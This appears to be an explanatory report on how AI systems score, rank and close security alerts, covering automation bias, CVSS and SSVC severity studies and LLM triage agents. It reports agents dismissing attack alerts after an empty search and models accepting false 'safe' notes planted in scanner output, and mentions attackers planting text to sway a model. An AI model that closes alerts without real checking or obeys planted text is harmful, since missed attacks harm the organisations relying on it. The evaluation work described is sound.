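# How AI outputs shape threat prioritisation and analyst over-reliance in security operations

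## How security teams rank alerts and where AI enters

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. An alert is an automatic notice that some activity may be an attack. Large organisations receive far more alerts than their analysts can read. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that an enterprise receives upwards of 3,000 a day, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. Every SOC therefore ranks its alerts. Some go to the front of the queue, some wait, and some are closed without anyone looking at them.

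Security teams used to rank alerts mostly by fixed rules and analysts' judgement. AI systems now also score, sort, explain and close alerts, and write up the resulting incidents. A wrong output can do harm directly, by putting the wrong alert at the top, or through an analyst who accepts it. Measuring either effect requires a clear description of the workflow, a few exact terms and some arithmetic.

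### One alert, from detection to report

*The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) describes the work of every SOC as one sequence: collect data, detect threats in it, triage the alerts, investigate those that matter and respond to real threats.

An employee in the accounts department opens an emailed Word document. The document starts PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, and the script contacts an unfamiliar server. Detection software on the laptop has a rule for this pattern and raises a medium-severity alert. The alert goes to the SIEM (security information and event management system), where the SOC gathers logs and alerts from across the organisation. Many cases start with an alert like this. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the SOC staff surveyed said that alerts from security software on individual machines trigger a response from their team. Automated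 SIEM alerts were named by 78%, and evidence that analysts found while hunting for attackers on their own initiative by 63%.

Triage, the first review, comes next. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which tier 1 analysts triage, tier 2 analysts investigate, and tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden attackers and do forensic work. For the Word document, the tier 1 analyst has perhaps a few minutes to check whether anyone in accounts normally uses files that run scripts and whether the server has turned up before. Many alerts are what *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls benign triggers. The rule has correctly matched a suspicious pattern, but the activity is legitimate in that organisation, and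 only local context reveals it. The analyst then either escalates the alert to another reader or closes it, in which case nobody may ever look at it again.

Suppose the analyst escalates the alert. A tier 2 analyst searches the logs around the event and finds that the employee's account logged in to a file server an hour later, from an address it had never used. Together the two events suggest a stolen password, though neither looks serious alone. The team disconnects the laptop, resets the password and checks the file server for signs of copying. Afterwards somebody writes an incident report covering what happened and when, which systems the attacker reached, how serious the attack was and what the team did. Managers use the report to decide what to fix, and lawyers may use it to decide whom to notify, so a wrong severity or a missing server can affect those decisions long after the attack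 has ended.

### Five points where an AI output can act

An AI system can score an alert's severity, order the queue, give a verdict with an explanation, close alerts automatically, or draft a report.

Severity is how much harm a flaw or incident could do. In the invented case, a fixed rule set the severity to "medium", but a model could read the alert and set the level instead. Software flaws have their own rating schemes. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10 using a fixed set of judgements, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account first, and how badly a successful attack would expose or damage data. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree. The user answers a series of questions, such as whether attackers already exploit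 the flaw and how much the affected system matters to the organisation, and the answers lead to an action such as "track" (keep watching) or "act" (fix it at once) rather than a number. In either scheme, a single wrong judgement can change the result, and researchers have measured how often language models make such errors.

According to Ndichu and colleagues, surveys of SOC practice have found that ranking alerts by severity alone is inadequate, and production systems commonly combine severity with the importance of the machine, the user's recent behaviour and intelligence about known attackers. An error in this ranking can move the Word alert from the first page of the queue to the ninth, where it remains available but goes unseen if analysts never get that far.

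Tools built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can search the logs themselves and return a verdict, malicious or benign, with a paragraph of reasons. Tsegai and colleagues say they use language models because an analyst can inspect these reasons and override the verdict. But a fluent explanation can also convince the analyst that a wrong verdict is right.

Some systems automatically close the alerts they judge benign, so no analyst sees them. *CORTEX* (2025) cites one such system, AACT, which imitates analysts' past actions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a filter, already running for a security company's customers, that removes 82% of false alerts while misclassifying at most 0.1% of malicious ones. These figures come from the developers' own evaluation on their own data. If they hold elsewhere, removing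 that many false alerts is well worth misclassifying so few malicious ones.

LLM agents have a weaker record. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded company activity, including a staged attack, and gave five common agent designs 1,247 alerts to close or escalate. The designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack-related alerts. The agents' search records suggest why. When a search for activity surrounding an attack alert returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed the alert at least 88% of the time, although an empty result only means that one search found nothing. The agents also searched no harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though nobody revisits closed alerts. The same researchers' own design, which independently challenges each proposed decision, missed 3.1%.

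Both figures deserve less weight because 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample came from two web-server rules that never fired on harmless activity. A one-line instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The test mostly measures how agents treat an attacker scanning a website, and only two of the alerts involved an intruder gaining higher privileges. It does show that an agent with access to the right evidence can still fail to look for it.

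AI enters last in the drafting of incident reports, where its use is already common. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports a survey of 536 practitioners by SANS, a security training company, in which 40% said their teams use generative AI to write incident reports and 56% said their teams use it to analyse logs. If a draft describes a successful login as an attempted one, the incident looks less serious than it was, and whoever edits the draft has to notice a single wrong word on an otherwise accurate page.

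### Errors, and reliance on them

A false positive is a benign item judged malicious, such as a harmless accounts macro that the AI system labels an attack. A false negative is a malicious item judged benign, such as the stolen-password case closed as a routine script. The number of each depends on the base rate, which is the share of items in the queue that are malicious. In security, this share can be tiny. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

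At that rate, 10,000 alerts include one real attack. A hypothetical AI system that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts would flag about 100 harmless alerts along with the real one. Its "malicious" verdicts would be right about one time in a hundred, while its "benign" verdicts would be wrong about once in a million. An analyst who accepts every "benign" verdict without checking will therefore go months, possibly years, without seeing a reason to stop, which makes the habit hard for the analyst to notice.

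Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output when a reasonable check would have shown the error. An analyst who accepted "benign" over-relied if the file server's login records were one click away, but not if the server kept none. A main cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary evidence or one's own check. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, apply the concept to alert triage, where they see analysts as at risk of relying on automated aids despite contradictory information.

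The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the AI system wrongly flags the payroll server as compromised and the analyst disconnects it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the Word alert carries no warning and nobody opens it. A wrong "benign" verdict falls between the two definitions, because the analyst who closes the alert is both following advice and missing an attack. Studies of systems that give no warning and studies of systems that label alerts "benign" may therefore measure slightly different errors under the same name.

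Analysts can also rely on AI too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) restates the distinction in human factors research between misuse of automation, which is over-reliance, and disuse, where people ignore a useful aid, often because it has raised too many false alarms. Calibrated trust lies between the two and matches how often the system is right on the kind of item at hand. If an AI tool is right about 98 phishing emails in 100 but only 60 unusual cloud logins in 100, an analyst with calibrated trust spends little time rechecking the emails and a lot on the logins. A single overall accuracy figure will not help that analyst much. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for their decisions. Measurements of automation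 bias in aviation or medicine can therefore suggest what to look for in a SOC, but not how large the effect will be there.

### When analysts can open only some of the alerts

Accuracy is an even more misleading measure when analysts can't open every alert. In a hypothetical example, a SOC receives 1,000 alerts in a day, 10 of which are real attacks, and its analysts can open only 100. An AI system ranks the alerts, and the analysts open the top 100 and recognise every real attack among them.

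| | Better ranking | Worse ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts in the top 100 | 9 | 6 |
| Harmless alerts in the top 100 | 91 | 94 |
| Real alerts that nobody opens | 1 | 4 |
| Alerts on the wrong side of the line | 92 | 98 |
| Accuracy | 90.8% | 90.2% |

Among 1,000 alerts, ten of them real attacks, the worse ranking drops three more attacks out of the top 100 and puts three harmless alerts in their place. Missed attacks rise from one to four, but the six additional errors lower accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, which most buyers would consider minor. A system that labelled every alert benign would be 99% accurate and miss all ten attacks.

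Tests that report only accuracy are therefore weak evidence about a SOC, where the more important measure is how many real attacks rank high enough for analysts to have time to review them. The harm in this example also didn't require over-reliance, since the analysts handled every alert they saw correctly. Even complete scepticism towards verdicts would not have caught the four alerts that ranked too low for review, unless someone had also checked a sample of the low-ranked alerts.

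### What a human check is worth

Where an analyst does review what the AI system has judged, a real threat gets through only if both fail:

P(threat missed) = P(AI misses) × P(analyst misses, given that the AI missed)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI system misses 10 attacks in 100 and analysts working without it miss 20 in 100. If the analysts' misses were independent of the system's, together they would miss 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%, of attacks. People who propose a human check as the safeguard tend to have a figure like this in mind.

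The model's failures and the analyst's are usually related, partly because some cases are hard for both. An attacker who imitates routine administration, for example, can fool a model and a person alike. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2002), a study of reading X-ray films for cancer, treats the person and the advisory tool as one composite system. The system's dependability often rests on the diversity between the two, because a second reviewer who misses the same tumours as the first adds little.

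The other part is the verdict itself. Suppose that seeing the word "benign" on the screen raises the analyst's chance of missing an attack from 20% to 60%. The analyst and the AI system together now miss 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%, of attacks, three times as many as before, although the system is no less accurate. The analyst's check still helps, since the system alone would miss 10%, but the analyst now catches four of every ten attacks the system missed, instead of the eight they would have caught without seeing the verdict. Automatic closure is the extreme case, because nobody checks the alert and the whole 10% gets through.

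An experiment on prescribing software shows that the rise is real, at least in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants whose decision aid failed to raise an alert missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants with no aid. Correct advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. At those rates, an aid that is right more than about 60% of the time reduces total errors even though people over-rely on it, provided that it fails on ordinary cases. That assumption may be fair in a hospital, but it is weaker in security because an attacker who learns what the AI system overlooks can choose to do exactly that. Researchers have since measured the effect of wrong verdicts on analysts triaging phishing.

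The formula assumes that any attack the AI system flags will be caught. Where the analyst makes the final decision, an attack can also be missed because the analyst dismisses a correct flag. If the system flags 90 of every 100 attacks and the analyst dismisses 5% of those flags, another 4.5% of attacks are missed, nearly as many as in the over-reliance example. Frequent false alarms would raise that 5%. A SOC that trains its analysts to distrust the AI system across the board may therefore miss fewer attacks through over-reliance but more through dismissed flags.

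### Unequal costs and the threshold for escalation

A missed attack can lose a company its customer data, while a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time. It makes little sense to weigh these errors equally, and the difference in harm can be used directly to set the alert threshold.

Let p be the probability that an alert is real, M the cost of missing an attack and F the cost of escalating a harmless alert. Closing the alert has an expected cost of p × M. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Escalation is cheaper whenever

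p > F / (F + M)

If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful, the SOC should escalate any alert with more than a 50% chance of being an attack. If a missed attack is a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, that threshold drops to about 0.1%. At a base rate of 0.01%, the SOC should then escalate any alert that is about ten or more times as likely as average to be an attack. Most escalated alerts will be harmless, even when the policy is working as it should.

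A verdict of "benign" hides all of this. It could mean a 0.01% chance of an attack or a 40% chance. Labelling an alert "benign" whenever the chance of an attack seems below 50% amounts to setting M equal to F, though nobody chose this. A displayed probability is better, but only if it is accurate. A threshold of 0.1% is worthless if alerts scored at 0.1% turn out to be attacks 2% of the time.

Designers of alert filters account for the asymmetry between missed attacks and false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues describe the usual aim as suppressing as many alerts as possible while keeping the rate of missed attacks tolerable, typically under 2% in production systems. Much less is known about the analysts who receive the alerts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments have tested how confidence displays and similar signals change analysts'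 decisions to escalate, especially when one type of error does more harm than the other. Not many teams monitor missed threats. In Bromiley's survey, 25% track recall, the share of real threats that AI caught, while 45% track the time and money it saves them.

The threshold can only fall so far, because the harm done by a false alarm depends on which other alerts the analyst leaves unopened while checking it. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts flooded with false alarms cope by muting whole categories of alert, skimming by severity and relying on the tool's scores, which creates the misses that the low threshold was meant to prevent. Once the SOC is at capacity, lowering the threshold further only lengthens the queue. The team should instead use the harm each attack would cause to help order the queue, so that an alert with a 1% chance of an attack on the payroll server comes before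 one with a 3% chance of an attack on the lobby display.

### How widely security teams use AI in 2026

SANS (2026) surveyed 444 SOC analysts, administrators and managers and found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. Much of the remaining use is by individual analysts acting on their own, with no agreed way of checking the output.

Adoption figures for AI products that investigate alerts by themselves vary widely. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a vendor survey, 40% of respondents had deployed AI in the SOC and 56% were evaluating or piloting it. Gartner put adoption of AI SOC agents at 1 to 5% of the market in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven't reached*. A year of growth and the survey's looser definition may explain some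 of the gap. The same article, which covers a report by Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud and Oliver Rochford of Aunoo AI, adds that vendors' statistics often count a feature that somebody switched on, or a buyer who is "exploring" the idea, as adoption. The sources are also less independent than they look, since SANS takes sponsors for its surveys and Bromiley works at Prophet Security.

Vendors' favourite measure of success, a fall in the number of alerts, deserves the most suspicion. Merlin Gillespie, chief technology officer of the security firm Cybanetix, warns in the same article that such a fall may mean the AI system is suppressing signals rather than detecting threats better. Analysts in the SOC can't tell the difference until someone finds an attack among the suppressed alerts.

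## Tests of how AI models misjudge severity

A model's mistakes are easiest to measure with no analyst present. Researchers give the model flaws or incidents that people have already rated, then compare its ratings with the human ones. This shows how often the model errs and in which direction, but not whether an analyst would have accepted a wrong answer.

Models can have the same accuracy but err in different directions, and the direction of the errors matters as much as their rate. A model that overrates items as often as it underrates them adds noise to the queue. One that mostly overrates them fills the front of the queue with minor items, and one that mostly underrates them leaves serious items at the back.

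Several of these tests have models score written reports of software flaws, which is a different task from triaging live alerts. In a flaw report, someone has already found the flaw, explained it and argued that it matters, and nearly every report describes a real flaw. Most alerts, by contrast, concern harmless activity, and whoever triages them has to find the evidence in the logs. These results therefore apply most directly to teams deciding which flaws to repair first.

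### Eight models and 240 bug reports

Bug bounty programmes pay outside researchers to report flaws in a company's software. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested how well language models rate the severity of such reports. They took 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software. For each report, the vendor and the reporting researcher had agreed on a full set of CVSS judgements. They used these judgements as the correct answers, which made 43 reports critical, 77 high, 94 medium and 25 low, with one having no severity.

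The eight models are old by the standards of 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B date from 2023. GPT-4o, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 followed in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The researchers prompted most of the models in four ways, with or without a worked example and with or without instructions to reason step by step, for a total of 30 configurations.

The two best configurations chose the right severity level for 49.58% of the reports. Answering "Medium" every time would have scored 39.17%, and an older statistical method based on word frequencies scored 42.92%. With only 240 reports, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about six points, which is barely smaller than the models' lead over the word-frequency method. Extra training on about 4,000 other reports raised one small model's accuracy to 56.25%, but the researchers picked its settings using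 the same 240 test reports, so that figure is optimistic.

Most errors in this test were overestimates. Each configuration scored between 45.4% and 91.0% of reports above the agreed score, and between 7.2% and 47.9% below it. A configuration that underestimated 47.9% of reports can't have overestimated more than 52.1%, so at least one erred almost equally in both directions.

Many of the errors were also large. Depending on the configuration, between 5.0% and 41.6% of predictions were at least two levels off, such as a low-severity flaw rated high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Feng and colleagues suggest that, apart from poor calibration, low scores are harder to justify. A high score needs only one plausible route to serious harm, whereas a low score requires that no such route exists, and few reports contain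 evidence of that.

A model can overrate much of the queue and still underrate the items that most need attention. With the worked example, GPT-3.5-turbo placed 46 reports in the critical class, close to the true 43. Qwen2.5-7B placed only two there, so it missed at least 41 of the 43 critical flaws.

Small models matter because many companies won't send details of an unpatched flaw to an outside AI provider, so they can only use models that run on their own machines. With the plainest prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused to score 70 of the 240 reports and Mistral-7B answered a different question 116 times. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study with the network company Cisco, tried a similar approach with short pieces of vulnerable code. The study's preferred small model, CodeLlama-7B from 2023, had a mean squared error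 of around 7, or a typical error of about 2.6 points on the 10-point scale, which is nearly the width of the "Medium" band.

### Why the scores come out too high

The CVSS base score rests on eight judgements. Four concern how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw: from where (AV), how complicated the attack is (AC), what account privileges it needs (PR) and whether a victim has to do something (UI). Three concern the harm to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), which roughly mean reading data, altering it and knocking a service offline. The eighth, Scope, records whether the attack crosses from one security authority into another. Each answer has a fixed numerical weight. When Scope is unchanged, the calculation is

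Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Score = Exploitability + Impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

If the attack has no impact, the score is zero. Since the arithmetic is fixed, a wrong score comes from a wrong judgement or a miscalculation. Feng and colleagues closely read the models' reasoning on four reports and found three kinds of wrong judgement, all of which raise the score.

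In the first, the model treats possible harm as actual harm. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and its author added that an attacker could, for example, plant a login key or a hidden control page on the server. The flaw itself exposes no data, so the agreed confidentiality rating was "none", but every model that gave a usable answer rated it "high". DeepSeek-R1's reasoning went from overwriting a file to running code to reading data, as though each step had already happened.

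Models can also mistake severe damage for a crossed authorisation boundary. The CVSS specification gives an example in which a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. The damage is severe, but Word and those files fall under the same security authority, so Scope stays "unchanged". All the models in the study answered "changed". A current frontier model answered correctly, but it may have memorised the example, which appears word for word in the specification.

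The third error is treating missing information as the worst case. For example, a report on a flaw in a software library may not state whether programs using the library pass it data from the internet. The models often flagged a report as incomplete and then gave a higher rating anyway. Any extra caution belongs in the team's escalation threshold, where people can see and change it. Building it into the severity score as well counts it twice.

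These explanations rest on four reports, and the researchers did not count how often each error occurred across all 240 reports. Other results fit the explanations only indirectly. The models did worst on types of flaw whose severity depends on details that reports tend to omit. Median accuracy was 28.6% for flaws that let someone upload a dangerous file and 62.5% for access-control flaws, although the samples for each type were small. Bounty payments also usually rise with severity, so people who report flaws have a financial reason to describe the worst that could happen.

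### One e-mail flaw and its many scores

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026 and the newest model in the study, made the first kind of error on a Huntr report. The report described a site that let users change the e-mail address on an account without entering the password. The model reasoned that an attacker could redirect the account's e-mail, request a password reset and take over the account, although the reporter had never claimed that a takeover was possible. It rated the harm to confidentiality and integrity as high and gave a score of 6.1.

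The researchers then had a model rewrite the report into fixed fields that separated the reporter's claims from the effect the test had produced. Given this version, Claude Opus 5.5 still mentioned a possible takeover but rated both kinds of harm as low, and the score fell to 4.2.

Under the formula, those two ratings alone can move a flaw from "High" to "Medium". A flaw that any logged-in user can exploit over the network, with no special difficulty and no help from a victim, has an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or about 2.84. If confidentiality and integrity are both rated high, each with a weight of 0.56, the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44), or about 5.18, and the score is 8.1 ("High"). If both are rated low, each with a weight of 0.22, the impact is about 2.51 and the score is 5.4 ("Medium"). Misreading Scope as well would raise the 5.4 to 6.4.

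The e-mail flaw has two published scores, 3.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database and 8.1 from Huntr, so it is not clear that 4.2 is right and 6.1 is inflated. An earlier rewrite stated that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, and it brought the model's score down to 2.4. Part of the improvement therefore came from the wording of the rewrite, and a team that adopted fixed fields would have to watch who fills them in.

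The two published scores disagreed on three of the four reports the researchers examined in this way. In a study by Wunder and colleagues, 68% of participants changed some of their own CVSS ratings when they assessed the same flaws again. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding as a reason for automating the work. If a model matches 50% of one set of labels, some of its other ratings may therefore still be defensible.

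Disagreement between people is a weaker explanation for errors that mostly go in one direction. The Huntr scores are negotiated with a researcher who usually earns more for a higher score, so any bias in them is probably upward. Most of the model configurations still gave higher scores.

### What inflation does to a repair queue

The score inflation that Feng and colleagues describe is uneven, because it depends on how a report is worded and what it leaves out, so it can change the order in which flaws are repaired. If a model instead added exactly one point to every score, the order would barely change, and only flaws near the maximum of 10 would bunch together. In that case, a team with a fixed rule, such as repairing everything above 7.0 within a week, would have more to repair but would still start with the right flaws.

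Suppose a team can repair three flaws this week, and a model has scored six. The numbers are invented.

| Flaw | Correct score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll site accepts a login without a password | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Anyone can read the customer database | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| A single request crashes the order system | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| File upload that "could lead to" an attacker running code | 5.4 | 9.1 |
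| E-mail change that "could allow" an account takeover | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| Error page reveals a software version | 3.7 | 5.3 |

The team repairs the file upload, the payroll login and the e-mail change because it uses the model's scores. With the correct scores, it would repair the payroll login, the database and the order system. The open customer database waits another week even though the model scored it correctly. A manager who rechecked its score would find nothing wrong, because the errors are in the scores of the flaws wrongly ranked above it. When the team can't repair everything, overestimating some flaws has the same effect as underestimating others. The same is true when analysts can open only some of the alerts.

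Feng and colleagues propose some remedies that don't require a better model. The model can supply the eight judgements and leave the arithmetic to ordinary software, since both DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama model gave 9.8 for a set of judgements that the formula scores at 10.0. It can also mark a judgement as undetermined instead of guessing. The security team can send a high rating to a person when it depends on a chain of possible events, a changed Scope or missing information. The researchers have not tested these measures together, and sending ratings to a person adds to the workload the model was meant to reduce.

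### Asking for an action instead of a score

*Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SSVC, which asks a few direct questions, is less exposed to inflation. The study used 384 real flaws and four inexpensive models: Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025. Each model judged each flaw three times for every combination of twelve prompting techniques and three imaginary organisations, for a total of 165,888 queries. The researchers fed each model's answers through the SSVC decision tree and compared the resulting action with the one based on ratings by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

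All four models recommended actions that were too urgent more often than ones that were not urgent enough, and three recommended actions that were too urgent more often than the right ones. For the organisation with the most at stake, the models' agreement with the reference answers was very low. Their Cohen's kappa scores were between 0.06 and 0.10, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When the measure gave partial credit for near misses, such as "attend" instead of "act", only DeepSeek-R1 reached the level conventionally called fair.

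A team choosing among the four models on accuracy alone would have picked Gemini 1.5 Flash. Of its roughly 41,500 answers, about 22,200 led to the right action and 11,900 to one that was too urgent. But it also gave the most answers that were not urgent enough, up to about 7,400. A likely reason for both results is that most flaws in the CISA data call only for "track", the least urgent action, and Gemini recommended "track" more than the other models did.

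The models did best at judging whether attackers were already exploiting a flaw, with a top F1 score of 0.79. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.43 at judging how much an attack would harm the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing. CISA doesn't publish answers to this SSVC question because they depend on the organisation, so the researchers wrote short descriptions of a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre and assigned them high, medium and low stakes. A real security team knows much more about its own systems, and a model given that knowledge might do better.

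Those three organisations are in different sectors, but the test doesn't show whether models treat some sectors unfairly, because the stakes were also meant to differ. The CVSS studies can't reveal a bias by language either, because Feng and colleagues used reports in English and Jafarikhah and colleagues removed all non-English entries.

### Why a second model is a weak check

Jafarikhah and colleagues ran a much larger CVSS test, with six models and over 31,000 publicly listed flaws. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, from 2025. They saw only the short public description of each flaw, typically about 270 characters, and made the eight judgements but did not give an overall score. GPT-5 did best, with an average accuracy of 79%, compared with 57% for always choosing the most common answer.

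| Judgement | Always the commonest answer | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 72.65% | 87.96% |
| Attack complexity | 83.85% | 84.66% |
| Privileges required | 49.51% | 71.61% |
| User interaction | 63.26% | 88.95% |
| Scope | 67.84% | 76.68% |
| Confidentiality | 45.36% | 76.05% |
| Integrity | 37.30% | 78.10% |
| Availability | 39.65% | 67.95% |

The 79% average can't be compared directly with the 50% in the bug bounty test, because it measures individual judgements and a score is only certain to be right if all eight are. If GPT-5's errors on the eight were independent, it would get all of them right for about 15% of flaws. The errors probably cluster on the harder flaws, so the real share is likely to be higher, but it will still be well below 79%. The results suggest that newer models are better at these judgements. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on every one, whereas Feng and colleagues saw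 no clear gain from stronger models among the older ones they tested.

The study doesn't report whether the combined scores would have been too high or too low, and the individual errors point both ways. Several models chose "network" too often for the attack vector and overlooked cases in which a victim has to do something. Both mistakes raise the score. But most also leaned towards "unchanged" for Scope, which lowers it, while the models reading full bug reports made the opposite mistake. This difference fits the idea that a persuasive report causes some of the inflation, although the two studies used different flaws and mostly different models. It also complicates Jafarikhah and colleagues' advice to give models richer descriptions, including working examples of the attack, because the bug bounty reports contained such examples along with their writers' accounts of everything that might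 go wrong.

The models also tended to fail on the same flaws. All six misjudged availability for 28.7% of flaws, while GPT-5's total error rate on availability was 32.05%, so the other five models were also wrong in roughly nine out of ten cases where GPT-5 was. If their mistakes had been independent, all six would have been wrong on about 0.4% of flaws. The exact size of the overlap is uncertain, because the study's equivalent figure for attack complexity, 17.9%, is higher than GPT-5's error rate of 15.3%, which is impossible if both figures describe the same flaws.

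A separate result also points to overlap between the models. The researchers trained several programs to combine the six models' answers, using correct ratings to learn when to rely on each model. Even so, the best combinations averaged 79.54%, compared with 78.55% for GPT-5 on the same flaws. The largest gain was three points, on Scope, and the gain on Availability was only 0.29 points.

A second model is a much weaker check than it appears, because both models may misinterpret the same vague sentence in the same way, and the security team then takes their agreement as confirmation. Disagreement is still useful for identifying flaws that a person should review, but agreement adds little confidence. A better check uses different information. Software that analyses the program can sometimes prove that an attacker has no way to reach the vulnerable part, and an inventory can show whether the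 company runs the program at all.

In a side experiment, the researchers added each flaw's public identification number to the prompt. Accuracy rose sharply because the models recalled the published score instead of working it out. A model that performs well on famous flaws in a vendor's demonstration may therefore do much worse on newly reported ones, which still need a score.

### Reassurance from a scanning tool

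People who report flaws want them taken seriously, but a model may also read text that makes a threat look harmless. *Trusting the Tool*, an October 2026 study, tested how models respond to notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects source code without running it. The researchers took pairs of C or C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and asked models to judge whether each function was vulnerable or safe. Some functions came with accurate notes about which safety checks the code contained, and others with false notes about the same operations. False assurances claimed that a missing check was present, and false alarms claimed that an existing check was missing. The models could have caught either kind of error by reading the code. For instance, one false assurance cited a check on line 12, which contained only a return statement.

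False assurances did more harm than false alarms. A DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerable functions with accurate notes but only 64% with false assurances. Of seven models the researchers tested later, four lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms had no such effect and sometimes helped. The same DeepSeek model correctly cleared 67% of the repaired functions with accurate notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because the alarm led it to examine the operation, where it found the check.

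Some models call nearly everything vulnerable, which leaves a false alarm little room to change their verdicts. To reduce this problem, the researchers measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with accurate notes:

Asymmetry = [P(safe, given false assurance) − P(safe, given true notes)] − [P(vulnerable, given false alarm) − P(vulnerable, given true notes)]

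The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers repaired ones. A result of zero would mean that the models follow both kinds of false note equally. The average across the seven later models was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24). Results varied by model. One from Alibaba found 87% of the vulnerable functions when they came with false assurances and 88% when they came with accurate notes.

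Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. The most promising instruction worked on the first set of functions but failed on a new one. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step before giving a verdict raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. Accurate notes improved accuracy by only about two points in the two configurations where the researchers compared them with no notes. A team that feeds scanner output straight to a model may therefore gain little accuracy when the scanner is right and lose a good deal when it wrongly reports that the code is safe.

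The tests covered eleven configurations of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, including Alibaba versions dated between December 2025 and July 2026. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The notes were artificial, and each function was shown without the rest of its program. Even so, the results suggest that the upward bias in bug bounty scores is not a fixed trait of language models. Models overrated flaws when a report stressed the danger and missed flaws when a tool reported no problems. Attackers can also try to influence a model's verdict by planting text in the data it reads.

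### From flaw reports to incidents

The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested dismissed many attack-related alerts, so models that inflate flaw scores aren't necessarily too cautious about live attacks. A flaw report describes the danger, but an agent investigating an alert has to find it. If the agent searches badly, it underrates the attack or misses it entirely.

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, measured how well models find such evidence. Their benchmark includes 25 simulated incidents, with 229 questions about what the attacker did. The incidents include ransomware, a compromised web server and infections that began with a phishing e-mail. The models could run forensic tools on network recordings, memory images and suspicious files. Of the eleven models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from the second half of 2025, while DeepSeek's reasoning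 model and o3-mini first appeared in January 2025. The other seven, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1, are from 2024.

On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 81.7% of the questions in each incident, and GPT-5 answered 80.7%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 in 5. A single missing answer can change how severe an incident appears if it concerns which servers the attacker reached or whether data left the company. Early errors also led to later ones. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious PDF from the network recording could not answer the later questions about what the PDF did.

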